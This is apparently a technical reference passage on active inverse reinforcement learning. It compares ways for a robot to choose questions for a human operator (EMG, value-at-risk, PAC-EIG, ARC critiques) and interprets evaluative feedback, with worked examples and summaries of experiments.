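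The gain can never be negative, since the new policy is by definition the best one under the updated belief and the old policy cannot beat it there. Averaged over all the possible answers, however, both ways of counting give the same total. The robot expects to hear that she minds with probability 0.1, so the gain as Cohn and colleagues define it averages 0.1 × 2.29 = 0.229. With the other comparison, it loses 1.31 with probability 0.1 and gains 0.4 with probability 0.9, which also comes to 0.229. The choice of definition therefore matters when judging a single answer but not when ranking questions, provided that the agent predicts answers from the same belief that it updates. (This check, too, is this reference's own.)

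EMG takes far more computation than AS. For each state it could ask about and each possible answer, the agent has to update its belief, find the best policy for the new mean reward, and compare that policy with the old one. In a grid of 441 cells with four possible moves, that means solving up to 1,764 planning problems to choose one question. If answers are continuous, the agent has to sample them instead; Cohn and colleagues used 500 samples for each question about rewards. They suggest reducing the computation by scoring only nearby states, or only places such as intersections, where the choice of action largely determines which part of the map the agent will see next.

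### Looking for large losses

EMG is an average, so a small chance of a disaster can score the same as a large chance of a nuisance. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look at how badly the agent's policy might do instead. The agent takes the most probable reward function so far and computes the best policy for it, $\pi_{MAP}$. Let $L_r(s)$ be the policy loss from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi_{MAP}$ and the true reward function is $r$. The score is the value-at-risk at a chosen level $c$, often 0.95:

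$$\text{VaR}_c(s) = \min\{\ell : P(L_r(s) \le \ell) \ge c\}$$

A state's value-at-risk is the smallest amount that the loss has probability $c$ of not exceeding. The agent asks about the state with the highest value-at-risk, updates its belief and repeats. It stops when the highest value-at-risk falls below a limit that the designer considers safe. Brown and colleagues argue that AS has no comparably meaningful stopping point. A designer can more easily decide how much loss is acceptable than how many bits of entropy are acceptable.

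At the 0.95 level, the score is 1 at junction A and 20 at junction B, so the robot asks about B. It would ask about B even if it rarely went there, because the score for B is calculated as if the robot starts there. The designer can limit this effect by letting the robot ask only about likely starting points.

The result also depends heavily on the level. At 0.9, the score for B drops from 20 to 0 because the robot's plan is right with probability 0.9. The robot therefore asks about A. A robot using the 0.95 level ignores any loss with a probability of 5% or less, whether the loss is 20 or 20,000. With EMG, a 4% chance of losing 20,000 would make a perfect answer worth 800.

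*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* gives a case where value-at-risk selects the less useful question. A robot faces two junctions in a row. At the first, one turn earns 2 and the other loses 2, and both lead to the second, where one turn earns 10 and the other loses 10. The robot knows the amounts but not which turn is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, its 0.95 value-at-risk is 22 at the first junction and 20 at the second, so it asks about the first. But 18 of the 22 comes from the mistake it might make at the second. If the robot is equally likely to start at either junction, its expected loss is 10.5. An answer about the first junction would reduce this to 9.5, and an answer about the second would reduce it to 1. (The figures are this report's own, for the paper's example.) The paper proposes counting only the loss from the immediate choice, but still describes value-at-risk as a strong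 method.

In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) look at the differences between policies that might be best. In their illustration, a robot has four moves to collect food for a person whose tastes it does not know. Only two routes are worth considering. Both include a cherry and neither reaches a pear, so the robot needs ratings only for the apple on one route and the corn on the other. A method that tried to learn the whole reward function equally well would ask about all four foods.

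The agent first draws reward functions from its belief and finds a good policy for each, which gives it a set of candidates. Let $\hat G(\pi)$ be its belief about the expected return of policy $\pi$. It picks the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain, and then the question that should tell it most about that difference:

$$\pi_1,\pi_2 = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} H\big(\hat G(\pi)-\hat G(\pi')\big)$$

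$$q^* = \arg\max_q I\big(\hat G(\pi_1)-\hat G(\pi_2);\ \text{answer to } q\big)$$

Here $I$ is again information gain, this time about a difference in return. Lindner and colleagues considered measuring information about which policy is optimal, but that would require a probability for every possible policy. It would also waste questions on policies that are almost equally good.

If the reward belief is Gaussian, the agent can use variances in place of these entropies and choose the question that leaves the smallest variance. In the two-junction example, the difference in return between left and right has a variance of 1 at A and 144 at B, so the robot asks about B. If it reaches B only one time in five, the variance there falls to 5.76, which is still larger than at A, so it still asks about B. With EMG, it would switch to A. Variance grows with the square of the stakes, so it gives more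 weight than EMG to rare but large mistakes.

The beliefs in this example are not Gaussian, though, because the operator has only two possible preferences at each junction. If ordinary entropy were used instead, the size of a mistake would not matter, so the robot would ask about A. The exact Gaussian method also assumes that each answer is a weighted sum of rewards plus noise. A rating fits this description, but an action answer does not, so an agent that asks action queries would need an approximation.

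### Learning where the policy falls short

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* also proposes a score of its own, PAC-EIG. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and EIG for "expected information gain". A policy meets the PAC standard if its loss is below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. To find out where its policy $\pi$ might fail, the agent considers how much better each alternative action could be:

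$$R(s,a) = \max\{0,\ Q^*(s,a) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))\}$$

It then puts each of these losses into one of three classes. The policy is "correct" if the loss is zero, "approximately correct" if it is below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, and "not correct" otherwise. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ is there because a loss of that size at every step would add up to $\varepsilon$. If $E$ is the full list of classes for all states and actions, the score is

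$$\text{PAC-EIG}(s) = I(\text{answer to a question about } s;\ E)$$

An alternative is to score a question by how much information it would provide about the total loss. The paper rejects this with an example in which an agent can choose a safe action worth 0 or one of two others, worth +50 and −100, without knowing which is which. The other two average −25, so the agent chooses the safe action and gets 50 less than the best choice would have given it. The agent is already certain of this loss, so no answer can add information about it, and the question scores zero even though learning which action is worth +50 would improve the agent's result by 50. PAC-EIG avoids this mistake by considering each alternative action separately.

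Choosing the question that most reduces the expected loss would be more direct. EMG does this for action queries, except that it averages over starting states. But if the answer is a whole demonstration, the agent would have to update its belief and plan again for every demonstration the operator might give, which the paper calls "prohibitively expensive."

In the two-junction example, PAC-EIG is 1 bit at A and 0.469 bits at B, the same as the uncertainty scores, because the classes do not record how far a mistake exceeds the threshold. An appendix to the paper defines the classes slightly differently, with the lowest containing every loss up to half the limit. With a limit of 2 or more, both possible losses at A would fall into that class, so the robot would ask about B. A weighted version multiplies each loss by how often the policy visits the state, so states the robot never visits do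 not count.

| Score | Junction A | Junction B | The robot asks about | If it reaches B one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AS | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | A | A |
| Information gain about the reward | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | A | A |
| EMG | 0.5 | 2 | B | A |
| Value-at-risk (0.95) | 1 | 20 | B | B |
| Information Directed Reward Learning (variance) | 1 | 144 | B | B |
| PAC-EIG | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | A | A |

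PAC-EIG comes with a guarantee that the agent will not get stuck. If no policy meets the PAC standard yet, there must be a state where the agent's action has a real chance of being seriously wrong. The agent's working policy always takes the action most likely to be optimal, so this action also has a real chance of being right. The operator would tend to answer differently in the two cases, and a question there must therefore provide at least this much information on average:

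$$\frac{\delta\left(1-e^{-\alpha(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)^2}{4|A|^2(|A|-1)^3|S|}$$

The agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so dividing it by this minimum gives a limit on the expected number of questions. The limit is extremely loose. For a grid of 64 cells with five actions, α = 2, a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, it is about 15 trillion questions by this reference's own calculation. In one experiment on a larger grid, the weighted version met the same standard within 50 questions. The paper does not claim that the limit is tight. In practice, the limit is useful for ruling out a trap like the jail.

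### Looking only one question ahead

Cohn and colleagues proved that EMG picks the best possible question when the agent may ask exactly one question, in its current state, and must commit to a fixed policy after the answer. Since the agent can learn nothing more after that, it should follow the policy with the highest expected value under its updated belief, and EMG selects the question that makes this value highest on average. The result also assumes that the agent's belief predicts the operator's answers correctly and that the agent can calculate the gain exactly.

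In practice an agent can usually ask again, and then the best single question may not be the best one to start with. Suppose a shortcut crosses two lawns. The robot gains 1 by taking it if the operator minds neither lawn and loses 10 if she minds either. It thinks the chance that she minds is one half for each lawn, independently, and it can ask about only one lawn at a time. If she says that she does not mind the first, the shortcut is still worth −4.5 on average and the robot stays on the path. If she does mind, it also stays on the path. Each question therefore has an EMG of zero, so the robot asks neither, although the two answers together would be worth 0.25. In this case it would do better to use information gain, which is 1 bit for each question. (This example is also this reference's own.)

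To plan a sequence of questions, the agent would have to treat its belief as part of the state. Every possible answer leads to a different belief, after which the agent can ask any question again. The resulting problem is a Bayes-adaptive MDP, which Cohn and colleagues describe as intractable to solve in all but the simplest cases. With 441 possible questions and four answers to each, there are 1,764 question-answer combinations for one step, about 3.1 million for two and about 5.5 billion for three.

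Scoring questions in pairs would solve the problem with the two lawns. But Cohn and colleagues note that a fixed pair commits the agent to its second question before it has heard the first answer. An agent that recalculates EMG after each answer can use the first answer to choose the second question, and in their small test problems this did about as well as the best fixed pair.

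## Experiments comparing strategies for action queries

EMG is the best way to choose a single question, but an agent usually asks several and rarely has time to score every possible question. In 2011, Cohn and colleagues compared EMG with AS under both conditions in two simulated worlds. They measured policy loss and used an agent that asked about random states as a baseline.

### Puddle World

Puddle World is a 21 × 21 grid with 441 states. The agent starts in one corner and moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. Moves are deterministic, and the task never ends. Two centres on the grid each produce a reward or a penalty that fades with distance, so there may be a goal and a puddle, two goals or two puddles. Each centre can be in any of 25 places and have either sign, which gives 25 × 25 × 2 × 2 = 2,500 candidate reward functions.

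For each trial, Cohn and colleagues drew one candidate at random as the true reward function. The operator was a program that followed the optimal policy for that function. The agent could ask up to five questions.

The test used four discount factors, which determine how far into the future rewards still matter. The corner farthest from the start is 40 moves away, so the middle column of the table shows the share of the total weight on the first 40 steps, as calculated for this reference.

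| Discount factor | Weight on the first 40 steps | Result after the first question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | almost 100% | EMG better throughout, AS about as good as random |
| 0.9 | 98.5% | EMG better on questions 2 to 4 |
| 0.99 | 33% | Smaller difference, AS better on questions 4 and 5 |
| 0.999 | 4% | EMG better again |

EMG did best on the first question at every discount factor. This was almost guaranteed, because the true reward function was drawn from the agent's own prior, as the proof for a single question requires. The later questions are a better test of EMG because that proof doesn't cover them.

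At a discount factor of 0.2, the first two steps carry 96% of the weight, so the agent only needs to know what to do near its starting corner. EMG asks about that area, while AS asks about the most uncertain states anywhere, most of which are too far away to matter. EMG's advantage was statistically clear but tiny, since the average loss was below 0.001 before the agent asked anything. EMG also did better at 0.9, which matches the setting in which Lopes and colleagues originally tested AS.

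At 0.99, both the route and the destination matter. AS had the higher loss at first but the lower loss after the fourth and fifth questions. Cohn and colleagues point out that both methods look only one question ahead. EMG picks the best next question each time, but the five questions AS picks can be better as a set, as the example of the two lawns in the previous section shows.

Cohn and colleagues expected EMG's advantage to keep shrinking as the discount factor approached 1, but at 0.999 the advantage returned. EMG's queries were concentrated on the area around the goal. Because the agent will stay near the goal indefinitely, a few steps too close to a puddle on the way there matter very little by comparison. AS's queries covered both the goal area and the area around the puddles, without favoring either.

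EMG therefore does best when most of the value depends on one part of the world. This can be the area around the start, as for a campus robot on a single short errand, or the place where the agent ends up, as for a robot that will circle the same few buildings for months.

### When computing time is limited

In the other world, a highway, the agent's car can move left, move right or stay in its lane. The other cars hold their lanes and drive at constant speeds. The reward depends on whether the agent's car is colliding with another car, tailgating it, trailing it or driving on the shoulder. The agent is given the penalty for driving on the shoulder, 0.2, but has to learn which of 1,000 combinations of the other three weights fits the operator. It asks its questions before it starts to drive, so Cohn and colleagues averaged the policy loss over possible starting situations.

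The other cars' speeds vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states, and Cohn and colleagues had to estimate Q-values from simulated drives and draw the candidate questions at random. The operator's policy came from similar estimates, so it was not always optimal for the operator's reward function. To allow for this, the researchers set α to 40, which treats the answers as reliable but not infallible. At this value, an action whose Q-value is 0.1 higher than another's is about 55 times as likely to be the answer (this reference's own arithmetic).

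AS scored a question about 200 times as fast as EMG, which has to plan a new policy for each possible answer. When both had the same time to choose one question, AS was better under short time limits but did not improve with more time. EMG did improve, and it overtook AS when the limit was at least 3 seconds.

EMG needed about a second per question in these tests. By this reference's own estimates from the reported speeds, EMG had scored about three candidates after 3 seconds, while AS had scored about 600. EMG's pick of the most valuable of three random questions was therefore as good as AS's pick of the most uncertain of 600. Scoring more candidates helps AS find a more uncertain state, but not necessarily one that matters more.

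The 3-second figure is for one program running on 2011 computers, and it would be lower on a faster machine. The speed ratio could also rise or fall, because it depends on how long the agent takes to plan a policy.

Cohn and colleagues combined the two methods in a hybrid. AS ranks 16 random questions, and EMG scores them in that order until time runs out. The agent then asks the highest-scoring question. The hybrid matched or beat both methods at every time limit.

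They also tested sequences of up to seven questions. Three of the agents spent about 2 seconds on each choice:

- AS chose from 400 random questions.
- EMG chose from 2 random questions.
- In the hybrid, AS picked 2 questions out of 16 and EMG chose between them.

AS did better than EMG, and the hybrid did better than both. The shortlist added only about 4% to EMG's computing time. EMG with four random questions took twice as long and gave the best results overall, although the hybrid beat it on the first two questions. With larger sets of candidates, EMG and the hybrid continued to improve, but AS did not.

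The shortlist works only if valuable questions tend to be uncertain ones. As an example constructed for this reference, suppose that 15 of the 16 candidates are like the fountain in the previous section and the other is like the hospital forecourt, where a mistake is unlikely but serious. AS ranks the forecourt last, so EMG never scores it, even though its value is four times that of any other question. A designer could reduce this risk by adding a few high-stakes, low-uncertainty questions to the shortlist.

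In his 2016 thesis, Cohn gave a theoretical reason to expect uncertain questions to be useful. Let $H_{max}$ be the agent's highest uncertainty in any state about which action is optimal, measured as entropy with natural logarithms. With $N$ candidate reward functions and values between $V_{min}$ and $V_{max}$, he proved that

$$\text{expected policy loss} \le \left(1-e^{-H_{max}}\right) N\,(V_{max}-V_{min})$$

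Reducing the highest uncertainty therefore lowers an upper limit on the loss. But the limit is very loose. With the 2,500 candidates of Puddle World, it rules nothing out until $H_{max}$ falls below 0.0004, when the agent is already about 99.996% sure of the best action in every state (this reference's own arithmetic). The result supports using AS as a sensible substitute for EMG, but it doesn't show how well AS will do after five questions.

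### What the 2011 results depend on

Neither experiment used human operators, which Cohn and colleagues left to future work. In Puddle World, the answers were always correct. Human errors would slow any method, but they might hurt AS more than EMG. Because the 2011 version of AS ignores the margin between actions, it can ask about states where the best actions are nearly equal in value. People are probably least consistent in these states, and the answer matters least. EMG gives such questions a low value. This suggests that EMG could keep its lead with human operators, but the experiments did not test this.

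The agent's list of candidates also contained the true reward function in Puddle World and one close to it in the driving task. If an operator cares about something that no candidate includes, such as wheel noise outside an exam hall, EMG will miscalculate the value of her answers, and the guarantee for its first question no longer holds. AS has the same problem because it relies on the same list. The results do not show which method would do better in this case.

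Puddle World was also small enough for the agent to score all 441 questions using stored Q-values. The driving task is a better guide to larger worlds, where an agent can consider only a sample of questions. The exact numbers of seconds and candidates will not carry over, but combining a score that takes little computation with one that takes much more might still be an advantage.

The choice of measure helped EMG in Puddle World. Cohn and colleagues measured policy loss from the starting corner, which EMG is designed to reduce, while AS does not account for where the agent starts. This measure is reasonable for a robot that always leaves from the same depot. The driving task had no fixed start, and EMG still overtook AS, so its advantage does not come only from knowing the starting point.

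AS's main weakness does not depend on any of these conditions, because its formula would ignore the stakes even with a human operator in a large world.

### Tests of the value-at-risk method

In experiments presented at the 2018 Conference on Robot Learning, Brown and colleagues first compared their value-at-risk method with AS and random questions in gridworlds of 64 cells. Each cell had 48 features with random values, and the operator's reward was a random weighting of them. The value-at-risk method reduced policy loss faster than either alternative.

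A small grid with coloured cells illustrates the difference between AS and the value-at-risk method. After one demonstration, both methods select the same cell for their first question. AS then selects a cell beside a blue one, although the agent can't avoid blue from anywhere on that side of the grid and so has nothing to decide. The value-at-risk method selects a cell beside a yellow one, where the agent could avoid yellow if it knew that the operator disliked it.

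Brown and colleagues also used value-at-risk to choose critiques. The agent finds the state with the highest value-at-risk, follows its current policy from there for eight steps, and asks the operator to mark the good and bad segments. They compared this with ARC, Cui and Niekum's method, which selects trajectories by information gain. ARC achieved a lower loss for the same number of critiques, but took 866 seconds per round, compared with 0.01 seconds for value-at-risk. Brown and colleagues describe the speedup as three orders of magnitude, but their own timings show nearly five, a factor of about 86,000. An operator would not wait 14 minutes for each question, so value-at-risk may be more useful even though its queries are less informative.

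In this test, value-at-risk was only slightly better than choosing critiques at random. Brown and colleagues suspected that random trajectories were informative because nearly every cell affected the reward. When they built another grid with few rewarding features and few useful starting cells, value-at-risk's advantage was much larger. In a similar grid, random selection needed 3.45 times more demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. They designed these grids to bring out the difference, so this saving is not typical.

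Their other experiments were closer to real tasks. On a simulated three-lane highway, they drove the car themselves with a keyboard and then looked at which questions the agent would ask. As the demonstrations grew from 5 steps to 20, the agent's questions shifted to rarer situations and corner cases. A designer would want this shift, but the true reward function was unknown, so they could not measure whether the questions improved the driving.

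In the last experiment, a robot learned to place a vase in the centre of a cluttered table, and then to place a spoon in a bowl. For each question, it generated 50 random arrangements of the objects and asked for a demonstration in the one with the highest value-at-risk. Over 100 trials with up to ten demonstrations, it made smaller placement errors than a robot that picked arrangements at random. Brown and colleagues generated synthetic demonstrations from reward functions they wrote for each task, but they also tried the learned rewards on a real robot.

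The table tests provide the best evidence for the stopping rule based on value-at-risk. In these tests, the limit is a distance, such as how many centimetres out of place the vase may be. Brown and colleagues compared the robot's 0.95 value-at-risk with its actual worst error over 200 test arrangements. The estimate stayed above the actual error and came closer to it as the robot saw more demonstrations, so the robot could safely have stopped once the estimate fell within the limit.

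For tasks where the loss has no natural unit, they suggest dividing it by the value of the optimal policy. With a limit of 5%, the agent stops when it is confident of achieving at least 95% of the best possible value. This works only if the best possible value is positive. If every route open to a robot has a negative value, the percentage is negative too, and the rule would stop the agent at once.

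The rule also relies on the agent's own belief. If α is too high, or the reward model leaves out something the operator cares about, the estimated risk can fall below the limit while the real risk stays high. The synthetic demonstrations were unlikely to cause this failure.

### Tests of PAC-EIG

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning* compared a wider range of methods in 2025. For questions answered with a single action, it tested PAC-EIG and information gain about the reward against AS, value-at-risk, Kweon and colleagues' action entropy, and random questions. Each test covered 16 randomly generated grids and 150 rounds of questions. The agent had five actions, and each move had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. The simulated operators followed the answer model exactly, and the agent knew their α.

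One set of grids had 100 cells but only two possible starting points, with α = 4. The weighted version of PAC-EIG, which accounts for how often the agent's policy visits each state, reached zero policy loss within 50 questions. Value-at-risk, information gain and the unweighted version of PAC-EIG were slower and did about equally well. The advantage therefore came from the weighting, not from sorting losses into classes. EMG's results in Puddle World also showed that an agent that knows where it will start can save questions by ignoring places it will not visit.

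The other set had 64 cells and noisier operators (α = 2). Any cell could be the starting point, so the agent could ignore few of them. PAC-EIG and information gain performed about equally well, and both beat all the older methods except value-at-risk, which roughly matched them. Action entropy made little progress after about 50 questions because it again kept asking about near-ties.

The experiment in the grid with the jail used whole demonstrations, and both PAC-EIG and information gain found an optimal policy within ten of them in all 16 cases.

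The agent needed between 5 seconds and 5 minutes to update its belief after each round. Scoring the questions took negligible time by comparison for every method tested, so AS no longer had the practical speed advantage it had in 2011.

The paper did not test EMG, and neither did Brown and colleagues, who considered it too slow for a robot that has to choose in real time, so these experiments cannot show whether value-at-risk or PAC-EIG is better than EMG. The comparison might now be feasible on small grids. With 100 cells and five possible answers, EMG would have to solve about 500 small planning problems per question (this reference's own arithmetic), which may not take long compared with a five-minute update.

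### The bound on the number of questions

The previous section outlined why PAC-EIG needs only a limited number of questions, on average, to bring the loss below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof fills in the numbers:

1. If a policy loses at least $\varepsilon$ in total, its action in at least one state must be worse than the best action by $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ or more. Smaller mistakes at every step could not add up to $\varepsilon$.
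2. If the policy has a probability of more than $\delta$ of losing that much, there must be a single state where it makes such a mistake with probability at least $\delta/|S|$, since there are only $|S|$ states among which to divide the total.
3. One of the $|A|$ actions in that state must be optimal, so the one that the agent considers most likely to be has a probability of at least $1/|A|$. Together with step 2, this leads to the minimum information per question given in the previous section.
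4. The agent's initial uncertainty about its mistakes is at most $\log(3)\,|S||A|(|A|-1)$, because there are three classes of loss for every state, action and alternative action.

Dividing the initial uncertainty by the minimum information per question gives the limit:

$$\text{expected questions} \le \frac{4\log(3)\,|A|^3(|A|-1)^4|S|^2}{\delta\left(1-e^{-\alpha(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\right)^2}$$

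Doubling the number of states quadruples the limit on the number of questions. Halving $\delta$ doubles the limit, and halving $\varepsilon$ roughly quadruples it when $\varepsilon$ is small. For the grids of 100 cells, with $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this reference calculates a limit of about 9 trillion questions, far more than the agent needed in the tests.

The proof covers the unweighted version, but according to the paper, most of the argument should extend to the weighted one. The proof also measures the probability of a large loss by the agent's own belief, so the agent may meet the standard and still have a bad policy if the operator does not follow the answer model or the prior excludes her real reward function.

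### Larger problems

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues used QVIRL, their faster method for computing the posterior, to test active questions in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft whose position and speed vary continuously. The agent began with one demonstration, then repeatedly chose one of 100 starting states and received a ten-step demonstration from it. Over ten runs, choosing states by value-at-risk or by information gain about the reward worked much better than choosing at random. The experiment extends the results beyond small grids, but the agent asked for short demonstrations instead of single actions, and random choice was the only baseline.

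*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports another simulation, in which choosing questions by information gain took fewer queries than random selection when the reward had few dimensions. The advantage disappeared as the number of dimensions grew, and at the highest number tested, information gain needed more queries than random selection. The simulated task did not involve choosing actions in a grid, so the result may not apply directly to action queries. But the reward functions in Puddle World and the driving task had only a few unknown parameters, so success there is weak evidence that a method would work for an operator with dozens of separate preferences.

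In the same simulation, noisy answers increased both the number of queries needed and the relative advantage of choosing them actively. If this holds for action queries, the Puddle World results, which came from perfect operators, may underestimate how much the choice of question matters with a real person.

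## How critiques are turned into reward estimates

An operator who critiques a route labels parts of it instead of naming an action, so the agent needs a different answer model to learn from her. She cuts a proposed trajectory into good and bad segments, and Cui and Niekum's method puts every state-action pair from a good segment into a set $D^+$ and every pair from a bad segment into a set $D^-$. If the campus robot proposes eight moves and the fourth and fifth cross a corner of the lawn, the operator makes two cuts and labels the three segments, which gives the robot six good pairs and two bad ones.

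The robot's conclusions about the supervisor's reward function should depend on what she means by "bad". Researchers have built learning methods on several different meanings.

### What "bad" can mean

Suppose that the robot has three routes at a junction. By the operator's true reward function, the paved path has a Q-value of 7.29, the lawn 5 and a track through a flower bed 1. The robot turns onto the lawn, and she marks the move as bad. (The figures for this junction are this reference's own.)

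Cui and Niekum treat the label as a judgement about optimality, so "bad" means that some other action would have been better. The robot learns that the lawn is not the best route, but it does not learn how much worse the lawn is or whether to try the path or the flower bed instead.

The robot could also treat the label as a reward to add to its total. If it records "bad" as a reward of −1 for driving onto the grass and a delivery still earns 10, it values the lawn at −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. That is more than 7.29, so it crosses the lawn again.

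Labels used as rewards can also trap an agent in a loop. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that adding up labels is harmless if every correct action earns 1, every other action earns 0 and the task never ends. A delivery does end, however, and a robot two moves from the door earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 by going in. If it keeps rolling forward and back outside instead, it earns 1 on every second move, for a discounted total of 5.26 (again this reference's own arithmetic).

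*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) avoids the loop with TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method that learns to predict the trainer's response to each action in each state, then takes the action with the best predicted response. TAMER does not add up future responses, because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects. After enough "bad" labels, the predicted response to the lawn falls below that for another route, so the robot tries that route, which might be the flower bed. The robot learns what she approves of at this junction and at similar ones, but does not separately estimate how much she minds wheels on the grass.

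Knox and Stone suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route, which was safe but not the shortest, and the trainers rated each step from −50 to 50. Their average rating for the first step was 9.8 if their dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved passably, and −10.8 if it had behaved well.

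MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat feedback as a comment on the agent's current policy. They model it with the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than what the agent usually does:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

If the robot usually takes the path at the junction, choosing the lawn scores 5 − 7.29 = −2.29, so the operator marks it bad. If the robot usually drives through the flower bed, choosing the lawn scores 5 − 1 = 4, so she marks it good. MacGlashan and colleagues based a learning method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), on this model. COACH makes the robot less likely to choose the lawn after a "bad" and more likely to choose it after a "good".

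The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. Under the formula, a dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet the trainers of the passable dog gave it clearly negative ratings. They may have been comparing its route with the shortest one as well as with its past behaviour.

What the feedback is taken to mean can affect how well an agent learns. Shah and colleagues tested several learners in a 100-cell grid, using feedback generated by formula. TAMER did badly when the feedback was the immediate reward, because it considers only the next response. They also showed that the original COACH can settle on a poor policy because it ignores the discount factor, and they corrected this in a variant called E-COACH. E-COACH converges whether the feedback is a reward, a judgement of correctness or an advantage, but in general only to a policy that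 small changes cannot improve.

In other work, the agent treats a critique as advice about its policy and doesn't estimate a reward from it. In Argall, Browning and Veloso's *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher* (2007), the teacher demonstrates the task and then critiques the robot's attempt. Cui and Niekum describe the policy as a nearest-neighbour method, which means the robot copies the action from the most similar demonstrated state. If the teacher marks the result as bad, the robot has a reason not to copy that example in that situation.

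In *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*, Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010) let users scroll through a recorded battle in a strategy game and mark any available action as good or bad, including actions the agent had not taken. The agent then adjusted its policy to agree with the labels while also practising to increase the game's own reward. On one map, the agent had a winning policy after 20 episodes when it used half of one user's 33 labels, but it did not find one in 100 episodes of practice alone.

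Using this kind of advice doesn't require a model of how actions change the world. But if the university moves the path, the robot can only generalise from the behaviour it learned on the old one, whereas an agent that has learned how much the operator minds it going on the grass can plan a new route.

### The ARC algorithm

Cui and Niekum's method, Active Reward learning from Critiques (ARC), uses labels to update a reward belief. It takes $P(a \mid r,s)$, the exponential (or softmax) formula from the answer model for action queries, and uses it as the probability of the label "good":

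$$P(\text{good} \mid s,a,r) = p = P(a \mid r,s), \qquad P(\text{bad} \mid s,a,r) = 1-p$$

The likelihood of a critique is the product of these probabilities over all labelled steps. ARC samples reward functions from the posterior with a version of PolicyWalk that uses both sets of labels. It keeps only every twentieth sample because consecutive samples are similar.

To choose a trajectory, the agent goes through these steps:

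1. Draw reward functions from the current belief. Compute the optimal policy for each and follow it for a fixed number of steps, eight in the gridworld tests. Each run is a candidate.
2. For the first step of a candidate, average $p$ over the belief to predict how likely the operator is to mark it good.
3. Update the belief as if she had said "good", then separately as if she had said "bad", and measure how far each result is from the current belief.
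4. Add the step to the evidence with its expected label, and do the same for the next step.
5. Add up the gains, giving later steps less weight, and show the operator the candidate with the highest total.
6. When she has cut and labelled it, add the real labels to the evidence and sample a new belief.

The distance in step 3 is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If $b$ is the current belief and $b'$ the updated one, it is

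$$D(b'\,\|\,b) = \sum_r b'(r)\,\log\frac{b'(r)}{b(r)}$$

The gain from one step is the average over the two labels:

$$G(s,a) = P(\text{good})\,D(b_{\text{good}}\,\|\,b) + P(\text{bad})\,D(b_{\text{bad}}\,\|\,b)$$

This average is the information gain defined earlier for action queries, applied to an answer with two possible values. Cui and Niekum explain the weighting with the example of an action that the agent is 99% sure is good. The label "bad" would change the agent's belief a great deal but is very unlikely. With a reliable operator, "bad" would provide 6.6 bits of information, but the expected gain from asking is only 0.08 bits.

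The two labels rarely give the same amount of information. Suppose there are four possible actions and four equally likely reward functions, each of which makes a different action best. If the operator is reliable, "good" identifies the reward function and gives 2 bits, while "bad" rules out one of the four and gives 0.42 bits. (These figures are this report's own.) Cui and Niekum make the general point that positive labels tend to be more informative because most states have more wrong actions than right ones.

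### Why the agent does not build the trajectory step by step

With four actions, there are 65,536 action sequences of length eight from a single starting state, so the agent can't score them all. Cui and Niekum rejected the faster, greedy approach of picking the most informative action at each step, because it can produce a path of any shape, such as one that shuttles between two cells, and people would struggle to judge it.

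Each candidate in ARC follows a single reward function from start to finish, so the operator can recognise what the robot is trying to do. For example, she may see a robot that cuts every corner because it prioritises speed over protecting the grass, or one that takes long detours to stay on the paving. This restriction also sensibly excludes actions that are wrong under every sampled reward function, since the agent would learn little from them.

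The total for a trajectory is

$$G_{\text{total}} = \sum_i 0.9^{\,i}\,G(s_i,a_i)$$

The agent discounts later gains because it estimates each one as if its guesses about all the earlier labels were correct. If each guess independently has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that the first seven are all right is only 21% (this reference's calculation). Cui and Niekum used a discount factor of 0.9 in all their experiments, whether the agent was nearly certain of the labels or guessing, so the eighth step still got 48% of the first step's weight. A weight based on the agent's actual confidence might work better.

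The total does not limit how often the expected label changes along a trajectory, so an eight-step trajectory that alternates between good and bad could score well and need seven cuts. The eight-step trajectories in the gridworlds needed two cuts on average. Cui and Niekum suggest subtracting a penalty for each expected change if fragmentation becomes a problem.

### A small example and its cost

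Cui and Niekum illustrate the gain calculation in a 5×5 grid where every cell has one of five features. The agent started with two demonstrations and then asked four questions, each about a single action rather than a trajectory.

| After question | Expected information gain | Entropy of the reward belief | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60% |
| 1 | 4.28 | 231.6 | 32% |
| 2 | 4.26 | 159.9 | 28% |
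| 3 | 4.96 | 151.7 | 24% |
| 4 | 5.29 | 150.4 | 0% |

The agent tended to ask about features it had not seen yet, and its policy was optimal after the fourth question. But larger drops in entropy did not always bring larger improvements in the policy. The second question reduced the entropy by about 72 and the loss by 4 percentage points, while the fourth reduced the entropy by about 1 and the loss by 24 points. The fourth answer evidently resolved some uncertainty that affected the policy, even though the belief as a whole hardly narrowed. This was a single run in a tiny grid, and it used no trajectories, so it doesn't test steps 1, 4 and 5 of the algorithm.

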